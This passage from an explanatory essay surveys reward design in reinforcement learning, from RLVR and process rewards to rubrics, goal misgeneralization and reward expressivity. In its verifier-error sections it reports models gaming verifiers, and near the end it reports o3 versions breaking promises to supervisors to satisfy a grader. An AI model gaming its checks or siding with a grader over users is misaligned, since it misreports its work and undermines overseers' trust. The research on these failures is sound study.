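min(C, e^(R/β))

responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the second quantity is about 485 million, so in most cases coverage sets the limit.

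Exploration bonuses don't remove this limit. A method called XPO adds a bonus for novel responses to the training objective, and the number of responses it needs to have checked doesn't depend on C. But nobody knows how to carry out its optimization efficiently. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that explores only through the policies it trains can both use few checks and run in polynomial time. Their own algorithm does both when coverage is good. It uses extra computation while generating responses and narrows the search with the base model. Reducing the number of checks matters most when a human expert has to do them, and much less when a program can do them by comparing two numbers.

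Exploring step by step can help more. Suppose an answer contains 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability ½. C is about a million for the whole answer, as in the reset corridor, but the ratio is only 2 for each choice. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can exploit this difference under additional assumptions. Their theory concerns a simplified model, similar to a neural network in which training changes only the last layer, so it is more reliable for identifying obstacles than for predicting training times.

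Exploration bonuses have had some success in practice. Tuyls and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, rewarded answers whose internal representations differed from those of other answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model did as well on the 2024 AIME with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained by ordinary GRPO with 256.

### New solutions or sharper old ones

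Researchers test whether RLVR teaches a model anything new by comparing its *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves within k attempts, before and after training. For a single problem with success rate p, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 11 per cent and its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, and its pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent.

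Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. In maths, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

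A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the base model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

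They also found, in a check of only two AIME problems, that the base model gave the trained model's answers a fairly high probability, which suggests that training hadn't introduced them. Increasing the number of attempts per question in training from 8 to 32 helped slightly but didn't close the gap, and the researchers left open whether much larger training runs would. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

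Several later results support the view that RLVR mostly sharpens what the model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent per attempt. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs the model produced but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

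*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. One model had seen only solutions that reason forwards, another had seen only solutions that reason backwards, and a third had seen both. The third model initially picked a method at random for each problem, and reinforcement learning taught it which one to use. The other two carried their method over to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent because they had no alternative. Whoever supplied the example solutions therefore decided which methods reinforcement learning could choose from.

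Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100 per cent, so further training on it can't raise it much but can still concentrate the model on fewer approaches. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

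Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during this training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes may be due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once if the test is repeated.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, but a reward of −1 for each wrong answer can make the model's common mistakes less likely. If the model has even a small chance of success, some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to right ones.

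*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In the paper's simplified model, training can settle on a wrong approach before it finds a correct answer. This is a failure of exploration, and it doesn't necessarily happen in every form of reinforcement learning.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues identified problems that the model rarely or never solved, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued training with GRPO. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because a teacher supplied the missing methods, the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could have found those methods.

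The evidence for longer training is more modest. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled runs expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that sustained training improved reasoning a little, though better formatting produced a much larger gain.

For small and medium-sized models after ordinary training runs, most of the measured gain comes from sharpening. The claim that nothing new appears is harder to support, because whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts on average, which is practically never. If training raises the chance to 90 per cent per step, the model will solve the problem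 about 35 per cent of the time, even though the base model could already get each step right occasionally.

### Rewards for steps

A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps of an answer. Unlike an outcome reward, it can distinguish a failed attempt that went wrong in the last line from one that went wrong in the first.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in maths solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They then trained a model to predict the labels and scored each solution by the predicted probability that all its steps were correct. When this *process reward model* chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model trained on final answers. This shows that step labels help to choose between finished solutions, but not whether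 they make a good training reward.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores each step automatically. Another language model continues from the step several times, and the score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score therefore depends on how well that model can finish the problem or recover from a mistake.

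How the designer turns these scores into rewards matters as much as how accurate the scores are. A reward of 1 for each correct step has the same flaw as the bonus for each step forward in the corridor. The model can get more reward by padding its answer with trivial but correct steps.

A better option is to reward *progress*, the change in the probability of eventually solving the problem. Suppose this probability is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.5 after a good step, drops to 0.1 after a mistake, and ends at 0 with a wrong answer. The rewards are 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, which add up to −0.3. Every failed attempt at this problem totals −0.3 and every successful one totals 0.7, however many steps it takes, so padding an attempt with extra steps doesn't increase its total reward. Progress rewards are therefore potential-based shaping, with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

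Errors in the estimates don't change these totals, as long as the verified result replaces the last estimate. But if the scoring model also scores the final answer, the language model can earn more reward by writing an ending that the scoring model rates too highly.

But if the algorithm gives a whole answer one advantage based on its total reward, progress rewards have no effect, because they shift every total by the same amount and subtracting the group average removes that shift. They help only when the algorithm credits each step separately. The good step in the failed attempt above can then become more likely, even if all 16 attempts in the group fail. The shaping theorem applies to total reward, so a designer who credits each step only with its own progress has to rely on the estimates being right.

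In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict progress at each step, measured by how well a separate language model could continue from there. Adding these predictions as rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using outcome rewards alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

DeepSeek's researchers reported in early 2025 that they had tried process reward models and decided against using them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. Labels from models were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned reward model in a long training run, and retraining the reward model would have taken more resources and complicated the process. They still considered process reward models useful for ranking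 finished answers, and said their failures didn't prove the approach unworkable.

Another reason they rewarded only results was that they hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model explored. A step reward based on what a labeller recognizes as good reasoning could discourage a valid but unfamiliar method.

DeepSeek also abandoned *tree search*, which explores several continuations at each step and uses a value model to choose between them. It did so because there were too many possible continuations and a good value model was hard to train. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported gains from both the search and assigning credit more precisely to individual steps. DeepSeek's difficulties may therefore depend on the scale and design of the training run.

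Step rewards can be exact when the rules are written as a program. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions made by executable policies, so a program could check both the decision and the reasons. Outcome-only rewards reached their maximum within a few steps and then provided almost no training signal, because nearly all attempts succeeded, as at the lower end of the 16-attempt table. A reward for the reasons could still distinguish a good explanation from a lucky decision.

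### Rubrics, and whose judgement a reward carries

Many questions have no single correct answer. For these, designers can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that a language model wrote with the help of reference answers.

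A rubric gives partial credit, so the 16 imperfect answers in a group rarely all get the same reward. But somebody has to choose the weights, for example by making emergency advice worth five times as much as plain language. A doctor and a patient might choose different weights even if they agree on every medical fact. An RLVR task with one right number leaves much less room for such choices.

| Reward | Whose judgement it carries |
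|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | Whoever wrote the answer key and the matching program |
| Unit tests | The programmer who chose what to test |
| Human step labels | The labellers, and whoever wrote their instructions |
| Automatic step labels | The answer key, and the model that continues from each step |
| Rubric | The rubric's writer, and the model that applies it |
| Learned preference score | The people or models that compared answers |
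| Novelty bonus | Whoever chose the measure of difference between answers |

Such judgements can be several stages removed from a person. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek wanted a score that reflected people's preferences about helpfulness. It trained the scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers, but its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers in each pair. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference. The resulting reward reflects people's preferences only as far as DeepSeek-V3 judged them correctly.

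DeepSeek also added a reward that plainly expressed its designers' preference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers rewarded the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced performance on programming. The researchers knew the reward didn't help the model solve problems, but they kept it because people find the result easier to read.

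### Checks that accept wrong answers

A program that checks results leaves less room for opinion than a rubric, but a model can still exploit its gaps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the *verifier*, the program or model that checks it, accepts it. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

chance of reward = chance of a correct answer + chance of a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

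RLVR maximizes the sum, so it can raise the reward through either term.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documented this in tasks that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether an answer classified the given trains correctly. Models trained by RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed which individual trains went east instead of finding a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't trained this way, did not. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that RLVR caused the behavior, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

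*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) collects other cases. Language models acting as judges have accepted meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers. Test suites have accepted programs that pass only the visible tests. For example, a function meant to square numbers could just return 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. Answer checks have rewarded correct results reached by invalid reasoning. Process rewards address that last problem, but a learned scorer can also be flawed. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness scorer, the score rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

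Researchers disagree about how much training worsens reward hacking. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, some studies found that verifier error rates of up to 20 per cent did little harm to RLVR, and they attributed any hacking to the base model. Others found that training amplified even slight hacking, or that systematic verifier errors delayed learning or made it collapse.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of error the verifier makes. If it accepts a random 20 per cent of wrong answers, a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one only 0.2 on average, so training still favours correct answers. But if the verifier always accepts a particular trick, the trick earns as much as a correct answer, and which one the model learns depends on which it finds first. If the model solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts and uses the trick in 1 per cent, about 15 per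 cent of groups of 16 attempts contain the trick and only 1.6 per cent contain a correct answer. Pretraining then helps the model find the trick for the same reason that it normally helps it find solutions.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* a verifier before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs and looking for wrong answers that it accepts. Realistic bugs in checks for maths, code and structured commands to other software led to high rewards for answers that were mostly wrong. The experiments used search and simple learning programs, so they show that the flaws can be found but not how often a large model would find them. The designer also needs a stricter check to identify wrongly accepted answers, and that check may have the same flaw.

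## Does shaping encode the designer's values? The argument step by step

A language model that tricks its verifier earns reward for something nobody wanted. Critics of shaping have almost the opposite worry, that a trained agent only does what its designer had in mind. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. An agent can't learn a task with sparse rewards unless somebody guides it.
2. The designer chooses the guidance.
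3. The choice expresses the designer's preferences.
4. The trained agent takes on those preferences.

If all four are true, the agent's behaviour shows its designer's values, and not goals or methods that it found for itself.

This four-step version is a reconstruction, but parts of it have defenders. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) says that rewards come from "Humans". It describes the rewards in one racing program as human preferences that a developer turned into code, which covers the second and third premises. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that building how people think they think into AI systems doesn't work in the long run. Mathewson applies this to rewards and concludes that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. Shi and Knox's complaint that shaping carries biases about how to do a task also supports the third premise. None of them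 draws the full conclusion. Mathewson wants agents to follow human preferences, and objects mainly to the work of writing them down for each new task.

### Learning without hints

OpenAI's programs for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, provide evidence for both sides. As Mathewson recounts, OpenAI rewarded the programs for a weighted mix of signals from the game, which Dota experts chose because they thought these would lead to winning. In a separate experiment, OpenAI based the reward only on winning or losing. The agent still learned, but about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off somewhat partway through.

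AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play in 2017 and became stronger than AlphaGo. The reward was rare, coming once in a game of perhaps two hundred moves, but it was easy to find because the program played against itself and one side won every game. *Montezuma's Revenge* has no such opponent, yet Go-With-Uncertainty reached very high scores there without a shaping reward.

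The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. A critic can reply that a team without the budget for ten times as much training does need hints in practice. This is a fair point, and it is stronger for physical robots, which can't play millions of games overnight.

Alternatively, the critic can widen the meaning of "guidance" to include other kinds of help. Playing against a copy of itself gives the agent an opponent of suitable strength, pretraining gives a language model a better starting point, and Go-With-Uncertainty relied on rules about what counts as failure. This makes the premise much easier to defend, because some tasks are too hard for any algorithm without outside information. But the argument then applies to more than shaping, because an agent with only a sparse reward also has a designer who chose its opponents, its training text or its saved states.

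### No reward is neutral

The second premise is true of most shaping rewards, and equally true of most task rewards. Mathewson gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. Somebody decided that an upright pole was good, so the program rewards the agent for every step that the pole stays up. Even defining a win at Go required a decision. Rule sets for the game give different winners in rare cases, so the researchers had to choose a version that a computer could score in any position.

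A sparse reward also implies judgements about everything it leaves out. If a robot gets 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else, scratching furniture on the way doesn't lower its reward. A designer who cares about the furniture can add a penalty for scratching it, which makes the reward match the designer's objective better.

The critic may reply that this is a matter of degree, and a Dota-style reward does involve more decisions than a single reward for winning, which leaves the method open. Each term can add another opinion. But the number of decisions is a poor guide to their effect. A potential function can assign a different number to each of a million states without changing the best policy, but in the corridor a constant reward of 0.1 per step made staying inside forever better than leaving.

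It also matters who makes the decisions. Mathewson notes that rewards have come from researchers, game experts and, more recently, large numbers of people who compare an agent's attempts. The people the agent affects may not be among them. A care home resident could reasonably ask who decided how to weigh a robot's speed against its noise, and the question would be just as reasonable if the robot had a single sparse reward.

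### Opinions about how to win

The third premise, that every choice of reward is a preference, is too simple, as Sony AI's program for the racing game *Gran Turismo* shows. According to Mathewson, the researchers rewarded the program for progress around the track and penalized it for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. They found that a car behind a fast opponent would just follow it, because following earned plenty of progress reward without risking a crash, so they added a reward for overtaking.

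The progress reward was based on the designers' opinion about how to win, and they changed it when it led to the wrong behaviour. They also wanted the program to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, and evidence that ramming an opponent wins races wouldn't have been a reason to drop that requirement.

One way to tell the two apart, then, is to ask whether the designer would keep the reward if the agent could get the same results without the rewarded behaviour. If not, the reward expressed a belief about means. If so, the designer wants the behaviour in itself, or for a reason that the stated results leave out.

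A critic can answer that the learning algorithm has no access to the designer's reasons. A bonus for overtaking changes the policy in the same way whether the designer thinks overtaking wins races or just enjoys watching it. If the designer is wrong that overtaking wins races, the agent may still keep overtaking long after training. People also misjudge their own motives. A programmer who rewards smooth driving in the sincere belief that it is faster may simply like it.

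All of this is true, but whether the reward contains a mistaken hint or an intended preference still determines what would correct the behaviour. A designer who knew more about racing could fix a mistaken hint, and writing the hint as a potential function would stop it from changing the best policy. Neither would remove a preference that the designer intends the agent to follow.

### Captured pieces, human gaits and energy

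Even a small reward for capturing chess pieces can make a program win fewer games, though the reward looks like a hint about how to win. Suppose the program gets 1 for winning and 0.01 for each point of material it captures, using the traditional values in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9. With one plan it captures the queen and wins 80 per cent of the time, and with another it captures nothing and wins 85 per cent of the time. The first plan is worth 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89 and the second 0.85, so to maximize its reward the program should take the queen.

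The designer, who cares only about winning, would choose the second plan, so the reward now ranks the two plans in a way that matches nobody's preferences. With a potential based on the pieces left on the board, the program would lose the extra points when the game ended, and the second plan would score higher. Counting pieces is only a rough guide to winning, since DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the results of its own games, became known for giving up pieces for long-term advantages.

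A bonus for a human-looking gait is harder to classify. A designer might add one to a walking robot because human walking seems stable. If the robot falls less often with a different gait, that designer has no reason to keep the bonus. But a designer making an animated film wants the character to look human even if another gait would be faster. Here the gait is part of the task, so calling the bonus shaping would be misleading. Someone building a hospital robot could have both reasons for the bonus and might not know how much each contributed.

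An energy penalty usually sets how much delay the robot should accept to save energy. If the reward function subtracts 0.02 for each unit of energy and 0.01 for each minute of delay, the robot should accept up to two minutes of delay to save one unit. No fact about the building determines that trade-off, although the cost of electricity might help the designer decide. The same penalty could also be a hint. If the battery often runs out before the robot arrives, saving energy helps it arrive, and the designer could drop the penalty after installing a larger battery.

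In these three cases, two designers with different purposes can write the same reward. The designer who added the chess bonus probably does not love capturing queens, but the added reward in the film character's case is not a hint.

### When a language model writes the reward

*Eureka*, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write reward functions. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the source code of a simulated environment, and wrote several candidates as programs. The system trained an agent on each, measured how well it did the task, and gave the results to GPT-4, which revised the best candidate. After several rounds, GPT-4's rewards led to better performance than expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. They often had little resemblance to the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated with them yet worked better.

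In these tasks, no person chose the hints, but people wrote the descriptions and the measures of success that the system used to compare the candidates. The designers decided what counted as success and left how to achieve it to the language model and a large number of trials. GPT-4's guesses also have human origins, because it learned from human text. But that text came from millions of writers, so learning from it doesn't show that the hints express the designer's values.

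Another experiment with *Eureka* put a person's preference back into the reward. The person watched a simulated humanoid run and described how it should run differently, and GPT-4 changed the reward in response. The new agent ran more slowly, but 15 of 20 people who compared the two agents preferred its steadier gait.

Related systems include Text2Reward, which also turns descriptions into reward programs, and REvolve, which uses human feedback to improve them. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites all three and applies the search for better rewards to language models themselves. In any such search, whose values count depends more on the measure used to select among candidate rewards than on who or what wrote them.

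### Drives without a designer

Natural selection, which inspired the experiment with the thirst penalty, is a case of shaping without a designer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Hunger gives an animal useful feedback many times a day, while offspring arrive rarely, if at all.

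Evolution has no preferences, so hunger can't express any. Rewards can therefore direct an agent towards useful intermediate goals without passing on anybody's values. The example of hunger also weakens the contrast in the critic's conclusion between goals an agent got from elsewhere and goals that are its own. People usually regard their love for their children as their own, even though natural selection helped to produce it.

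A critic could fairly object to this comparison because a company may profit from how its agents behave, while evolution doesn't profit from anyone's hunger. Even if the two processes work alike, the company has reasons to choose one reward over another, and other people have reasons to object to its choice. Replacing the company's engineers with an artificial evolutionary process wouldn't answer the objection, because someone would still have to choose what that process selects for.

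### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues mention evolution because they found something similar in trained agents. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin on its way to the end.

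They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high training reward, because here the agent scored badly on a reward function that was correct. The table describes four such experiments.

| Reward in training | Conditions in training | Conditions in the test | What the agent did |
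|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | One yellow line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

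These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise. No designer preferred the right-hand side of the screen to the coin. The agent with the keys is especially relevant because collecting keys is the kind of progress a designer might reward as a hint. Nobody did so here, but the agent came to pursue keys anyway. Langosco and colleagues suggest this happened because keys were easier to get than opened chests and usually led to them during training. A designer who avoids shaping therefore can't be sure that the agent will pursue only the task reward.

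The *CoinRun* agent didn't even have one consistent substitute for the coin. The training method, PPO, uses one part to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest.

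The objector can reply that the designers still caused the behaviour, because they put every coin on the right. They did, but by accident. The fourth premise requires showing that the agent shares the designer's preferences, which is much harder than showing that the designer's choices shaped the agent.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Agents trained this way also found coins elsewhere. In these experiments, the variety of situations greatly affected what the agents pursued, even though the reward stayed the same.

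Rarer exceptions may not be enough to change what the agent learns. Suppose only one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place. An agent that always runs to the end and misses that coin still averages 9.99 out of 10, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging a policy by its largest expected loss compared with the best possible policy. The agent loses the full 10 in the unusual level, no matter how rare that level is. The paper proves that approximately minimizing the largest loss protects against this kind of failure, while approximately maximizing the average doesn't if the situations that reveal the failure are rare enough. Training must still include such situations or a way to generate them.

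### Goals from earlier training

Agents could also pick up goals by accident and pursue them incoherently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that looked for coloured shapes in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one object and then a different one. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

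The researchers scored each object for each agent, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined how often the agent would choose one over the other. A difference of 1 means that the agent picks the higher-scoring object about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training.

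Those preferences depended on the order of training. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned to value the second goal's new shape much less than they otherwise would have.

This gives the critic some support, because a designer who rewards progress early in training and later removes that reward can't assume its influence has gone. The evidence is indirect, because both stages used ordinary rewards for reaching an object, and neither contained a hint. It also counts against the idea that the agent picks up values. Shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent usually followed colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line.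 Neither pattern corresponds to a preference the researchers put into the reward.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The fourth premise could also fail in a more basic way. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success used in learning from the states that an agent has learned to bring about. If training stops before the agent is put to use, only the learned goal continues to guide it. The essay discusses AI safety researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not what trained agents optimize.

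Turner's argument starts with policy-gradient training, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action. If a robot picked up rubbish because it recognized rubbish, training makes it more likely to recognize and pick up rubbish again. This can happen without the robot representing the reward, let alone seeking it. On this view, a reward function resembles a training schedule more than a statement of what is valuable. Turner regards shaping as a prominent example, because a designer can reward a step without thinking the step is valuable in itself.

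Others disagree. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms are meant. The simulated bird that looked for worms used its reward to compute a new plan at every step, so a change in the reward could immediately change its behaviour. A trained policy network in a robot may run without a reward, in which case the designer's hints affect its behaviour only through what it learned from them during training.

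Language models might also learn to seek reward because, before reinforcement learning begins, they have already trained on text that discusses rewards and graders. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely in them than he did when he first made the argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The versions came from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

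The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the documents had the grader reward completion | Promises broken when they had it reward honesty | Difference |
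|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. Across 14 programming evaluations, models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Their choices in disputes that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to exploit flawed tests raised the average effect of these documents from 33 to 86 percentage points.

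This is the best evidence for a critic who thinks that reinforcement learning makes agents serve whoever controls the reward. But it fits badly with the fourth premise as stated. A model that had taken on a preference for honesty should keep its promises whatever the grader rewards. The late version's behavior changed with what the grader rewarded, and in one condition it broke its promises although it had read in the documents that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The researchers also tested unfinished versions and deliberately set the two authorities against each other, so the percentages don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

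Even an agent that adopted every preference in its reward could find its own methods. Sony's designers used plenty of shaping when they trained a program to race in *Gran Turismo*. They rewarded progress and overtaking, and the program learned to beat champion drivers, but the designers couldn't have written down the sequence of steering and braking that won the races.

### What a single number can express

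The critic's argument also assumes that a reward can express a designer's values. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests a version of this hypothesis with an imaginary designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what task she wants Bob to do, then tries to express it in a reward that will make him do it.

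Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. For example, suppose Bob moves back and forth between two rooms and sets the lamp in each to red or blue, always using the same colour for a given room. Alice wants the rooms to have different colours and doesn't care which room gets which.

Each policy's return is then a part from the first room plus a part from the second. The good policies, red–blue and blue–red, together use each of the four possible parts once, and so do the bad policies, red–red and blue–blue. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the good policies cannot both score higher than both bad ones.

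Such cases also occur outside puzzles. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies best. The researchers also devised an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two buildings and still have no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know where Bob will be working.

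Alice can solve the lamp problem by adding the last colour Bob used to the state. A reward of 1 for choosing a different colour then expresses exactly what she wants. According to Bowling and colleagues, the original version fails because whether red is better than blue depends on what came before, which violates their fifth axiom. That axiom limits how an earlier step can change the preference between two continuations.

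Hard limits on behaviour cause a different problem. A taxi company might want to maximise its income while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A brings in 5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B brings in 10 with a score of −1. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Plan C brings in nothing but has a safety score of +1.

Now the company tosses a coin each morning and uses C on heads. If it uses A on tails, it earns 2.5 on average and has a safety score of 0.5. If it uses B on tails, it earns 5 and has a score of 0, which is still allowed, so it now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that such goals violate the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options equally with a third not reverse the preference between them. No single reward can reproduce the company's preferences in both situations.

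A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the company is being irrational, or that it should give safety a fixed weight against its other goals. Many people would resist that, since safety limits exist partly to prevent such tradeoffs. The result is also awkward for the critic, because if a designer's values include such a limit, a single reward can only approximate them, and an agent that followed the reward perfectly would still not have the designer's values.

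### Where goals should come from

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that needs food, for instance, benefits from seeing, remembering where it hid nuts and predicting what other squirrels will do. On this view, a simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce such abilities without a designer specifying each one. The paper says little about how long this would take. As Mathewson notes, a reward can represent a goal perfectly and still be so sparse that the agent never receives it.

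In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton criticized having a person judge an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, because the agent then can't learn that a plan the person dislikes would have worked. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which depend on what happens in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's report of how a cake tasted. For a user who wants to get fitter, a program might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward and adjust the combination if the user is dissatisfied.

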